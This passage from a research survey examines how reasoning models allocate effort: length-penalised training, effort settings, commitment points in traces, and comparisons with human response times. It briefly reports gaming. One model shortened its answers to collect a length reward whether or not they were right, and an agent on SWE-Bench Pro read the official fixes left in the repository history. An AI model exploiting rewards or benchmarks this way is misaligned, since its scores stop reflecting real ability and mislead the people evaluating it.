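with $\lambda = 1$, and they tried two forms of $R_{\text{length}}$. One paid 1 for any response shorter than the budget. This made the model's responses very short, probably because a very short response was sure to earn the payment whether or not the answer was right. The other paid 1 only if the length was within 100 tokens of the budget, and the researchers began with a looser limit of 600 tokens so that the model could learn the task first. This version followed its budgets, and its accuracy rose when the prompt told it to think for longer. It was still less accurate than a model trained with the original reward.

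De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on the value of computation. For a question $x$, a trace $z$ and the correct answer $y$,

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the trace and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with answering at once, and the last is the cost. The model writes four traces for each question, the researchers keep those with above-average rewards, and the model learns to imitate them. They repeat this five times.

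The comparison with answering at once doesn't affect which traces are kept, because $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the same for all four traces on a question and cancels when the researchers compare each reward with the average. Selection therefore depends on a trace's length and how likely it makes the correct answer. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, to earn the same reward, a trace that is 10 tokens longer must make the correct answer about 2.7 times as likely. On an easy question, every trace makes the correct answer nearly certain, so the shortest earns the highest reward. A longer trace can earn more on a hard question if it makes an otherwise unlikely correct answer likely.

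De Sabbata and colleagues compared this with STaR, a similar method that selects traces only by whether they reach the right answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method cut the average trace from 215 tokens to 146, with about the same accuracy (63.5% against 61.9%). The savings varied by question. On questions it could already answer without reasoning, a smaller model wrote about half as much as on the others.

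All these methods need someone to choose the price. *LACONIC* (2026) instead lets the developer choose an average length and finds the price during training. The aim is to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[L] \le B$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $L$ is the length of a response and $B$ is the budget. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{B} - 1\right)$$

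and keeps adjusting $\lambda$, raising it while responses are too long on average and lowering it when they are shorter than they need to be. Each token then costs $\lambda/B$. If $B$ is 2,000 and $\lambda$ settles at 0.2, the price is 0.0001 per token, as in the earlier worked example. The limit applies to the average, so a hard problem can take 6,000 tokens if enough easy ones take a few hundred. Here $\lambda$ plays the part of Wan and colleagues' shadow price.

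A developer can also make tokens scarce, as time was in Jensen's mazes. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), a model works through several problems in order with a fixed total number of tokens, and its reward is the fraction it gets right. If there are four problems, extra reasoning that raises the chance of solving one by 20 percentage points adds 0.05 to the expected reward. But if that reasoning uses up the tokens for another problem that the model would have solved 80% of the time, it also subtracts 0.20.

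Other methods surveyed in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) gradually lower the token limit during training or vary the penalty according to how often the model solves each problem.

### Reasoning that grows and then shrinks

Reasoning can also get shorter during training when the reward depends only on correct answers. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained several models on programming questions, school mathematics and common-sense questions. At first the reasoning traces grew longer while accuracy barely changed. Then both length and accuracy rose. Finally, accuracy levelled off and the traces became shorter. After training, the models kept their accuracy even when the researchers turned reasoning off.

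Singh and colleagues compare this to a person learning a skill, who at first thinks through each step and later does it automatically. On this account, the written steps help the model find correct answers, and training on those answers gradually teaches it to produce them directly. Traces would then get shorter because the model needs them less, even if training doesn't penalize longer ones.

I find the account plausible but not well established. GRPO, one of the algorithms Singh and colleagues used, favours shorter right answers, and right answers are most common late in training. That could shorten the traces even if the model still needed them. The published curve also combines several models and tasks, so it may hide differences between them. Singh and colleagues caution that a short trace doesn't prove that a model has internalised a task the way a person would. R1-Zero's responses,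 by contrast, grew throughout training, perhaps because the model never came close to mastering its hardest problems.

Once the traces began to shorten, the models' accuracy on tasks outside their training fell quickly and kept falling as training went on. A model's shorter reasoning on familiar problems may therefore reflect a narrower skill rather than better judgement of how much thought a problem needs.

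### A cost in training and a cost at run time

A cost that shapes a model during training may play no part in what the model computes afterwards. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a system in which the two stages are easy to see. Its budget is the number of answers that a language model writes to a question, from 1 to 16, before the system takes a majority vote. The researchers first measured accuracy on each training question at every budget and calculated the best one,

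$$b^* = \arg\max_b\left[\text{Acc}(x, b) - \lambda\, C(b)\right]$$

where $\text{Acc}(x,b)$ is the accuracy on question $x$ with budget $b$, $C(b)$ is the cost of that budget and $\lambda$ is the price. They then trained a small classifier to predict $b^*$ from 16 cheap features of the question, such as its length and whether it contains fractions.

The classifier's budget matched the calculated one more than 91% of the time. With an average limit of two answers per question, the classifier raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on competition mathematics from 51.7% to 56.2%, close to the 57.1% that the calculated budgets achieved. But it doesn't compare accuracy with the price of computation when it runs, so if that price doubled, it would assign the same budgets until someone retrained it.

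Most of the other methods have the same feature:

| Method | Cost in training | What the trained system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Graves | A price $\tau$ on each update | The input |
| Jensen and colleagues | 120 ms of a 20-second episode for each simulation | The maze, recent events and the time elapsed |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | A penalty based on a target length | The question and the target |
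| De Sabbata and colleagues | A price $\gamma$ on each token | The question |
| *LACONIC* | An adjustable price $\lambda/B$ on each token | The question |
| Zhai and colleagues | A price $\lambda$ on extra answers | Features of the question |

Doubling the time penalty in Russell's program would make it search less on its next move, but doubling $\tau$ after Graves's network has been trained would change nothing, because $\tau$ is not an input to the network. The network would keep using the stopping rule it learned for the old value. Jensen's planner does receive the time as an input, so it could learn to plan differently as time runs out. But every simulation in its training took 120 milliseconds, so it couldn't learn what to do if simulations became slower.

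On problems like those in a model's training, a good habit can produce the same reasoning lengths as weighing the benefit of more reasoning against the effort. The lengths can differ when the value of a correct answer or the penalty for longer reasoning changes but the problem stays the same. If a correct answer to one question became ten times as valuable, the best reasoning budget for that question might rise, but Zhai and colleagues' classifier would choose the same budget as before because none of its features describes the answer's value.

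A model can learn to respond to such changes if training includes them. L1 adjusts the length of its reasoning to the number in the prompt because that number varied during training, and developers can train effort settings such as low and high in a similar way. If they also varied the value of a correct answer and stated it in the prompt, a model might learn to reason longer when more was at stake. The usual reward gives every correct answer a value of 1, so it doesn't train the model to do this. The model might still respond to stakes because it first learned from human writing, in which people take more care over important matters.

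Human effort may also depend largely on learned rules, as Lieder and Griffiths suggest, so relying on a habit doesn't by itself make a model unlike a person. But Frömer's participants adjusted to a reward that could change from one trial to the next, so any rules they followed took the current reward into account. If a model has only a habit tied to how a problem looks, it won't think longer about the same problem when given a more important goal, even if the extra thought would be worthwhile.

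## What happens when the reasoning budget is changed

Training leaves a model with a usual reasoning length for each kind of problem, but developers and users can change it. They can cut the reasoning off, force it to continue, state a budget in the prompt or choose an effort setting. These changes may affect only when the reasoning ends, or they may also alter how the model tackles the problem. If they do both, "effort" covers several things, and a comparison with human effort has to specify which.

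### From hard caps to adaptive thinking

With a hard cap, a program outside the model counts the tokens and cuts off the output at a limit. OpenAI warns in its current guide that the cut may come before any visible answer, so the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. After the cut, researchers usually insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model answers from what it has written so far. If the model has no warning of the limit, this shows how useful a partial trace is, but not whether the model could plan for a deadline.

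A cap also has no effect on a trace that would have ended before reaching it. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) gave models different caps on reasoning tokens for multiple-choice questions. Allowing any reasoning at all raised accuracy by 12.74 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.48 to 2.10 points, and the models used between 7% and 20% of the larger cap.

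Forced continuation lengthens the reasoning instead. Researchers introduced it in 2025 with a model called s1, and *VERS* (2026) describes the method as ending the reasoning early or appending the word "Wait". To lengthen a trace, a program replaces the marker that would end the reasoning with "Wait", and the model continues from there. This sets a minimum length directly, but "Wait" also usually comes before rechecking, so any improvement in accuracy could come from the extra tokens or from the prompt to check.

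When a prompt states a reasoning budget, the model still controls when it stops. DeepSeek-R1 used about 8,000 tokens regardless of the number in its prompt, whereas L1 followed the number because its training rewarded doing so. Google let developers set a numerical budget for its Gemini 2.5 models, but according to its *Gemini thinking*, a model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget.

Effort settings use a label such as low, medium or high instead of a number. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), the model receives the label along with the prompt and has learned in training how to behave at each level. When Claude works as a coding agent, a higher level also means reading more files, running more tests and going further before asking the user for help. Comparing results between levels therefore doesn't by itself isolate the effect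 of longer reasoning.

The newest models combine effort settings with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each request whether to reason and for how long. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, developers set an effort level as "soft guidance" instead of a thinking budget, and the only hard limit is a cap on the whole output. Even the maximum level doesn't guarantee any reasoning on a given request, and Claude tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. Users can also change how readily the model reasons by adding an instruction such as "Please think hard before responding."

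OpenAI's settings run from none to max, though not every model supports all of them, and at each setting its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced a similar "thinking level" for Gemini 3, which Google now recommends over the numerical budget. These are the companies' descriptions of how their products should behave, and they don't show how closely the length of a reasoning trace follows the setting. They do mean that the length of a current model's trace depends on both the setting and the model's response to the problem, so a researcher has to hold one fixed to study the other.

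### Comparing traces at equal length

Most evaluations plot a model's final accuracy against the length of its finished traces. If a control shortens traces and accuracy hardly drops, the model may be using each token better, or it may just be stopping sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated these possibilities by comparing pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of tokens.

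The researchers used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects and offers up to ten answers per question. In one experiment, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B answered each question with and without a prompt giving a token limit and instructions to reason concisely. The researchers cut both reasoning traces at the same point, ended the reasoning and recorded the answer to which the model then assigned the highest probability. If a trace had already finished, they kept its answer.

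Forcing an answer in this way could distort it, so they checked the method. On finished traces, it recovered the model's own answer at least 98% of the time. When they substituted reasoning of the same length from a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points, so the forced answers depended on what the trace contained. Accuracy also rose with the length of the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, close to the 76.8% it reached when allowed to finish reasoning.

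The prompt with the token limit shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. As the limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond grew from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Doubling the limit lengthened a trace by about 1%. A model doesn't need to write more when the limit is generous, so tight limits better test whether it adjusts to the number. On GPQA Diamond, only 1.9% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit.

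The model did take in the announced limit. Carlon and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that try to read a piece of information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Just before the reasoning began, the probes could identify the limit with more than 90% accuracy, but once it was under way, they mostly did no better than chance. This result fits a model that registers a budget and then doesn't keep track of it, although a probe can miss information that a network holds in a more complicated form.

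At equal length, the prompt changed accuracy little, by −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. The model wrote somewhat less with the prompt, but its early tokens were not consistently more useful. This is consistent with the prompt changing only the length.

Another instruction had a larger effect. It gave no number but asked the model to reason concisely and put an early, usable answer first. On MMLU-Pro, median length fell from 1,083 tokens to 679, and accuracy after 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from traces that had already finished by then. But in pairs where neither trace had finished, the traces with the instruction were still 2.7 points more accurate, so the instruction had also changed the reasoning itself. After 2,048 tokens, the researchers could no longer detect a clear benefit.

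They then tested the effort settings of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. For each question, they cut off a high-effort run at the number of tokens a low- or medium-effort run had used to finish. The lower-effort answers were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points. This result does not by itself show that lower effort makes better use of each token.

Most of the advantage arose because the lower-effort run had reached an answer when the high-effort run was cut off. Carlon and colleagues cut all the runs at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which runs had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points to its lead. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy within those pairs. High effort could still be more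 accurate when it was allowed to finish.

On these questions, the effort setting mainly affects when gpt-oss stops reasoning. It also affects the early text, since a classifier could identify the effort level with 70% accuracy from the first 64 tokens alone.

This result complicates the earlier proposal to test whether goals and competence are entangled by comparing a model's accuracy at equal length under two different goals. Carlon and colleagues found a gap of up to 26 points between runs of one model with the same goal and the same number of tokens. A model that stopped early for one goal and late for another would show a similar gap even if it were equally skilled at both. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only pairs in which both runs are unfinished, but those pairs are unusual. At 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA Diamond were unfinished, and they probably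 came from the harder questions. Reporting the finished and unfinished pairs separately, as Carlon and colleagues did, would be better.

### Effort as a ceiling or a multiplier

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* suggests that an effort setting works as an upper limit that only long traces reach, rather than scaling up the work on every problem. On arithmetic, the two models it tested wrote about the same number of tokens at low and high effort. The setting changed length more on logic problems, where traces were already longer, but still far less than switching to a different kind of task did.

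Extra reasoning can also help mainly on hard problems. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), high effort raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the problems that people found hardest, but gave no such advantage on the easiest third. An ideal solver would save extra effort for the hard problems.

By contrast, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models can cost much more at higher effort levels even on tasks they also solve at low effort. The study ran eight models at several effort levels on mathematics, science questions and two sets of multi-step agent tasks that involve software tools. To check for wasted effort, it compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every level. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for such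 a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, Claude Sonnet 5 cost about three times as much at extra-high as at low. Across all the comparisons, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that adapts to difficulty. Anthropic says in its guide that Claude generally won't inflate its usage on simple tasks at higher effort. This seems to conflict with the threefold increase for Claude Sonnet 5, unless tasks that a model solves at every effort level don't count as simple.

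The earlier worked example helps show how odd the largest increases are. Raising the effort level might be like lowering the penalty per token. Cutting the penalty to a tenth raises the best length from about 460 tokens to 690 on a very easy problem ($k = 100$), but from 3,700 to 12,900 on a much harder one ($k = 4{,}000$). The easier the problem, the smaller the proportional increase should be. A solver that already succeeds 90% of the time has so little left to gain that even a millionfold cut in the penalty would lengthen its trace only sevenfold.

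Dollar costs can exaggerate the contrast, because reprocessing an agent's whole history is billed at every step. Even so, a 42-fold increase on a task the model could already solve looks more like a trained habit of doing more at a higher setting than like weighing the benefits of more reasoning against a smaller penalty for it. It is less certain that the multiplier is the same for all tasks. Tasks solved at every setting can show that a model's reasoning increases even on easy tasks, but not that it increases by the same factor on hard ones.

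Part of the extra cost comes from more model calls rather than longer reasoning traces. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. Turning reasoning off could also cost more than leaving it on. GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the version without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. The agent had replaced reasoning with more actions, so counting only reasoning tokens would have wrongly shown a saving.

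Higher effort also changed how agents worked. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained the official repairs in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol read the official repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning therefore came from finding the official repair. Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, on both the tasks they passed and those they failed.

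More effort sometimes came with worse results, but these results are poor evidence that extra effort harms performance. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, and in a separate set of repeated runs, such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance.

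The newest models don't respond to higher effort settings any more consistently. *Bench the Weights* (2026) tested how well agents find faults in neural networks. Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 25% at extra-high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 doubled its score from 12% at low to 24% at extra-high, probably because it worked for longer. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low, 35% at medium and 50% at extra-high. Random variation accounts for some of these differences, since two runs of a single model at the same setting scored 18% and 28%.

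Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) found a more specific failure in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, which tested models in small teams. Some tasks included necessary work that was nobody's job. In one, the model is placing its own orders in a purchasing department when a supplier announces a price rise. A colleague on leave has an approved order waiting, and a good teammate would notice it and place it before the price goes up. The scores count only tasks the model can solve alone when it has all the facts.

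Raising the effort setting improved the overall scores of five of the six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points. The sixth, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, lost 25.7 points on the initiative tasks, about half its score. At high effort it wrote more tokens but used fewer tools, so it read less of the team's shared files and never raised the problem in any of the runs it failed. Wu and colleagues' case concerns one model and one kind of task, and most of the other models took the initiative more often at high effort. But it shows that a model can reason for longer about its assigned job and, as a result, know less about everything else and do worse at the wider task.

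### Steering length inside the network

Prompts and settings reach the model as text, so they may change many things at once. Researchers can also change the model's activations directly. They find a pattern of increases and decreases across the activations, called a direction, that is associated with some behaviour. Adding the pattern should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken it.

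Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, first tested whether a model's activations predict how long it will reason. They gave competition mathematics problems to several open-weight models and trained a linear probe on each model's activations just before it began reasoning. For one model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.84 with the number of tokens the model then wrote. Results for other models were similar. Much of the variation in length is therefore predictable, and perhaps already fixed, before the model writes the first word of its reasoning.

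The researchers then looked for a direction in the model's activations that controls how long it reasons. For each of the four harder levels of problem, they took the average activations and subtracted the average for the easiest level. The four patterns had almost the same direction but grew in size with difficulty. Subtracting the average of these patterns from the activations while the model worked made its reasoning shorter and generally less accurate, but didn't change the length of the final answer. Adding a moderate amount improved average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by between about 0.5 and 2.4 points, depending on the model, but larger amounts could reduce accuracy. The intervention appears to work partly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning.

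The direction acts something like a length control inside the model, but it is uncertain what it controls. Sheng and colleagues built it from hard problems and easy ones, which differ in much more than the length of their traces. Adding it may make the rest of the network process the problem as a hard one, with longer reasoning as one consequence. The probe has the same weakness, because anything that reveals difficulty also helps to predict length. A better test would build the direction from long and short traces on the same question, then check that steering changes length without changing a separate probe's estimate of difficulty. At least the first half of this test is practical, since Sheng and colleagues cite earlier work that derived directions from responses of different lengths.

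Other directions affect length by changing particular habits, such as backtracking. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding or subtracting a direction changed how often models backtracked or expressed uncertainty. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reported that a direction taken from a model before reasoning training caused backtracking in the version trained to reason. The direction did more than make words like "wait" more likely. This result fits the earlier finding that DeepSeek's base model went back over its work before reinforcement learning. It also suggests that a trace's length may be the sum of many separate decisions to check, doubt or try again, rather than the result of a single quantity.

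### Reasoning after the answer has settled

A model that weighed the value of computation would stop once more reasoning could no longer be expected to improve its answer. To find out when the answer stops changing, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and forced the model to answer. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence $i$, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest jump:

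$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest jump in confidence, so the formula finds a boundary whether or not a real one exists. But in gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. After it, confidence stayed high and the answer rarely changed. On average, the boundary came around the middle of the trace, but this varied greatly between models. A version of Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These figures exclude problems the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where the answer is available before the trace begins.

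Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to recognise the boundary from the model's activations as it reasoned. Ending the reasoning there saved up to 55% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports similar savings from using probes to stop a model when its answer is unlikely to change.

The reasoning after the boundary can still change a settled answer if it contains enough errors. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in that text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs, but this fell to 72% when they altered half of them.

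Other researchers doubt that an early forced answer shows what a model has settled on. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) asked for the answer in two wordings at the same point in a trace. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time by the final third. If the model had already settled on an answer, even a wrong one, the wording shouldn't matter so much. Stopping as soon as repeated answers agreed gave the right answer only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model ran to the end.

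Probes of activations face a related problem. A network must represent a word in some form just before writing it, so a probe that appears to detect a decision may only be detecting the next word. In one experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in its conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids this problem by defining commitment through the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer, and using probes only afterwards to locate that information.

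Answers can also keep improving until late in the trace. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces from five models at every tenth of their length and found that accuracy rose most steeply after the 60% mark. This needn't contradict Scalena and colleagues, since sudden jumps at different points in different traces would average out to a gradual rise. When Ballon and colleagues replaced the traces with random tokens of equal length, accuracy stayed close to its level with no reasoning, and when they shuffled the real tokens, only a small part of the benefit remained. An intervention that adds length will therefore help only if the model uses the extra tokens for useful reasoning.

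Reasoning for longer often doesn't correct a wrong answer. Carlon and colleagues took traces in which Qwen3-14B was heading for a wrong answer and let the model continue for a long time. It ended with the right answer in 26.5% to 38.2% of cases, compared with 20.0% to 30.1% when it answered at once. It kept the original wrong answer in 35.8% to 55.8% of cases.

The commitment experiments found long stretches of reasoning that had no effect on the answer, but this alone doesn't show that a model is indifferent to how many tokens it uses. Such indifference would fit a reward like R1-Zero's, which didn't penalise tokens. However, a check that usually changes nothing can be worthwhile if it sometimes catches an error, like the extra time that online chess players spent on uncertain positions. To tell caution from waste, researchers would have to vary the penalty for each token or for a mistake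 while keeping the problem the same, and see whether the model checks more or less after the boundary.

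## Comparing reasoning length with human response times

The experiments described so far changed a model's reasoning budget to measure the effect on its answers. Other studies leave the budget alone and compare the length of the model's reasoning with the time people take to solve the same problems. Psychologists treat response time as a rough sign of how demanding a problem is, so a match might mean that the same problems are hard for both people and models. It might also mean that both ration effort in the same way, which is a much stronger claim.

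### The match across seven tasks

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to volunteers and to reasoning models, chiefly DeepSeek-R1. An early version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the *PNAS* version covered seven: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (working out how A compares with C from how each compares with B), intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver looks at pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new case. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on its effort.

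Within each task, the problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces. For R1, which nobody had designed to match human timing, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports an average correlation of 0.57. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, gives the range across tasks as 0.34 to 0.89. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average human time and average trace length was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

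A correlation of 0.57 means that human times account for about a third of the variation in R1's trace lengths within a typical task. The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven points, and a standard calculation gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1. The ARC puzzles also widen the range of times, and people spend some of their time on these puzzles clicking, because they build their answers by editing a grid. Within ARC, human times and trace lengths are only weakly related. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, calculated rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models, including R1.

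### Three objections

*PNAS* published three critiques in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* summarises the exchange.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues questioned whether reasoning tokens help models solve problems. They changed the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that models may have learned templates for how much to write, rather than adjusting their reasoning to each problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces do matter for accuracy, and that they grow with the features that make arithmetic harder for people, such as extra digits or a third number to add. They argued that the trace for 2 + 2 is close to the shortest a model will write.

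The accuracy result is only weak evidence that the reasoning is useless. Some of these tasks leave little room for improvement. Wang dropped arithmetic from the reanalysis because every reasoning model was already close to perfect at it. The effort setting also hardly changes how much gpt-oss writes on arithmetic, so comparing settings doesn't test the effect of longer reasoning there.

Reasoning clearly matters on harder problems. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 22 models on 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but seldom need specialist knowledge. Several models gained 0.6 to 0.9 points of ability between their lowest and highest thinking levels, on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans about three points. Gemma 4 31B scored about one point lower with reasoning turned off than at a medium level.

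The suggestion about templates is harder to dismiss, because a model that had learned to write more on certain kinds of problem would show much the same correlation with human response times as one that judged each problem individually.

Hu raised a different worry, that a trace may be scaffolding, meaning text that helps the model produce later text without recording the computation behind the answer. Its length might then be a poor measure of any cost. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can predict human response times even if the trace is an unfaithful record. People's spoken accounts of their own thinking are imperfect records too. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in language.

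This reply is enough to defend the prediction, but it is a weaker defense of the idea that length measures a cost, because some traces contain a lot of text the model doesn't need to reach its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which cutting out half of the reasoning barely hurt performance. Like Scalena and colleagues, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* found that models kept writing after they had settled on an answer, and ending those traces early saved up to 68% of the tokens. How often this happened depended on task difficulty. If the share of unneeded text changes with difficulty, the correlation between trace length and human response times could be higher or lower than it would be for the useful reasoning alone.

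Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that the behavioural match between models and people still needs explaining. They place the match at the "rational" level, by which they mean that both systems respond sensibly to what a problem demands, whatever happens inside them.

A bird and a car both take longer on longer journeys, and would do so even if neither had any reason to save time. Similarly, a match between a model's reasoning length and human response times does not show whether either the model or the person is economising on effort.

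### Changing the effort setting or the training

If the match came from a model calculating how much reasoning each problem is worth, it might depend on how much reasoning the user requests. Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang tested this in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of de Varda's tasks, leaving out ARC because they consider it more a test of vision than of verbal reasoning. Across whole tasks, the correlation between reasoning length and human times was 0.89 at every setting. Within tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the average barely changed between settings. Hu and Wang infer that training fixes how a model distributes its reasoning among problems.

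Their data are too weak to support that conclusion. Each comparison between two settings used 12 pairs of correlations (two models on six tasks). The Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, were between 0.41 and 0.43. This means the results are about 2.4 times as likely if the setting makes no difference as if it makes one. By convention, a ratio below three is inconclusive. Hu and Wang also say that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length of the traces, as happened on arithmetic.

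The study's finer comparisons are more persuasive. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder kinds of arithmetic, such as sums with and without a carry, and the harder kind took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slows people down when a sum is written in digits but not when it is written in words, and gpt-oss-120b's token counts showed the same pattern. Padding every answer by the same amount wouldn't produce these differences. But a carry adds a step, and any solver that writes out its steps will use more tokens on problems with more steps.

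The match is more sensitive to training. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared R1 with six smaller models that had been distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate its reasoning traces. On the same six tasks, the average correlation between trace length and human response time was 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for the distilled models. Before distillation, the smaller models had averaged 0.53 when prompted to think step by step, so distillation made them less like people in this respect. Hu and colleagues conclude that the human-like pattern emerges from reinforcement learning, and that models trained to imitate R1 learn only to write at length.

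The drop is large, but it doesn't establish that explanation. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, scored 0.56, only slightly below R1, so most of the match doesn't depend on R1's kind of training. R1 also learned from written examples, so it isn't a pure case of learning from reward.

Hu and colleagues say the imitators multiplied their old output by about 2.44, whatever the difficulty of the problem. But multiplying every length by 2.44 can't have lowered the correlation, because the researchers correlated the logarithms of the lengths, and the multiplication adds the same amount to every logarithm. The imitators must have lengthened some traces proportionally more than others. The 2.44 figure comes from comparing average tokens divided by accuracy, so we can't tell from it which traces those were.

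### Judgements with no right answer

Davidson used a judgement with no correct answer to test whether the match extends beyond the checkable problems that models usually train on. Each of 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs.

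Davidson controlled the difficulty by choosing which slurs the posts contained. If one post had a racist slur and the other had none, that difference was usually enough to choose between them. If both had the same slur, the reader had to look for other differences. In those cases people took 31% longer, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. Gemini's summaries of its reasoning also mentioned the posts' topics, replies and numbers of likes more often when the slurs were the same.

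For single decisions, human response time and trace length correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. A single response time depends on many other things, such as how fast the person reads and whether they were paying attention. When Davidson averaged the decisions within each of the 28 combinations of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of pairs left the correlation low, so the higher figure reflects real differences between kinds of case. A model's trace length is therefore a good guide to which comparisons people tend to find hard, but a poor guide to how long one person will spend on one pair. Something similar probably explains at least part of the gap between de Varda's correlations of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them.

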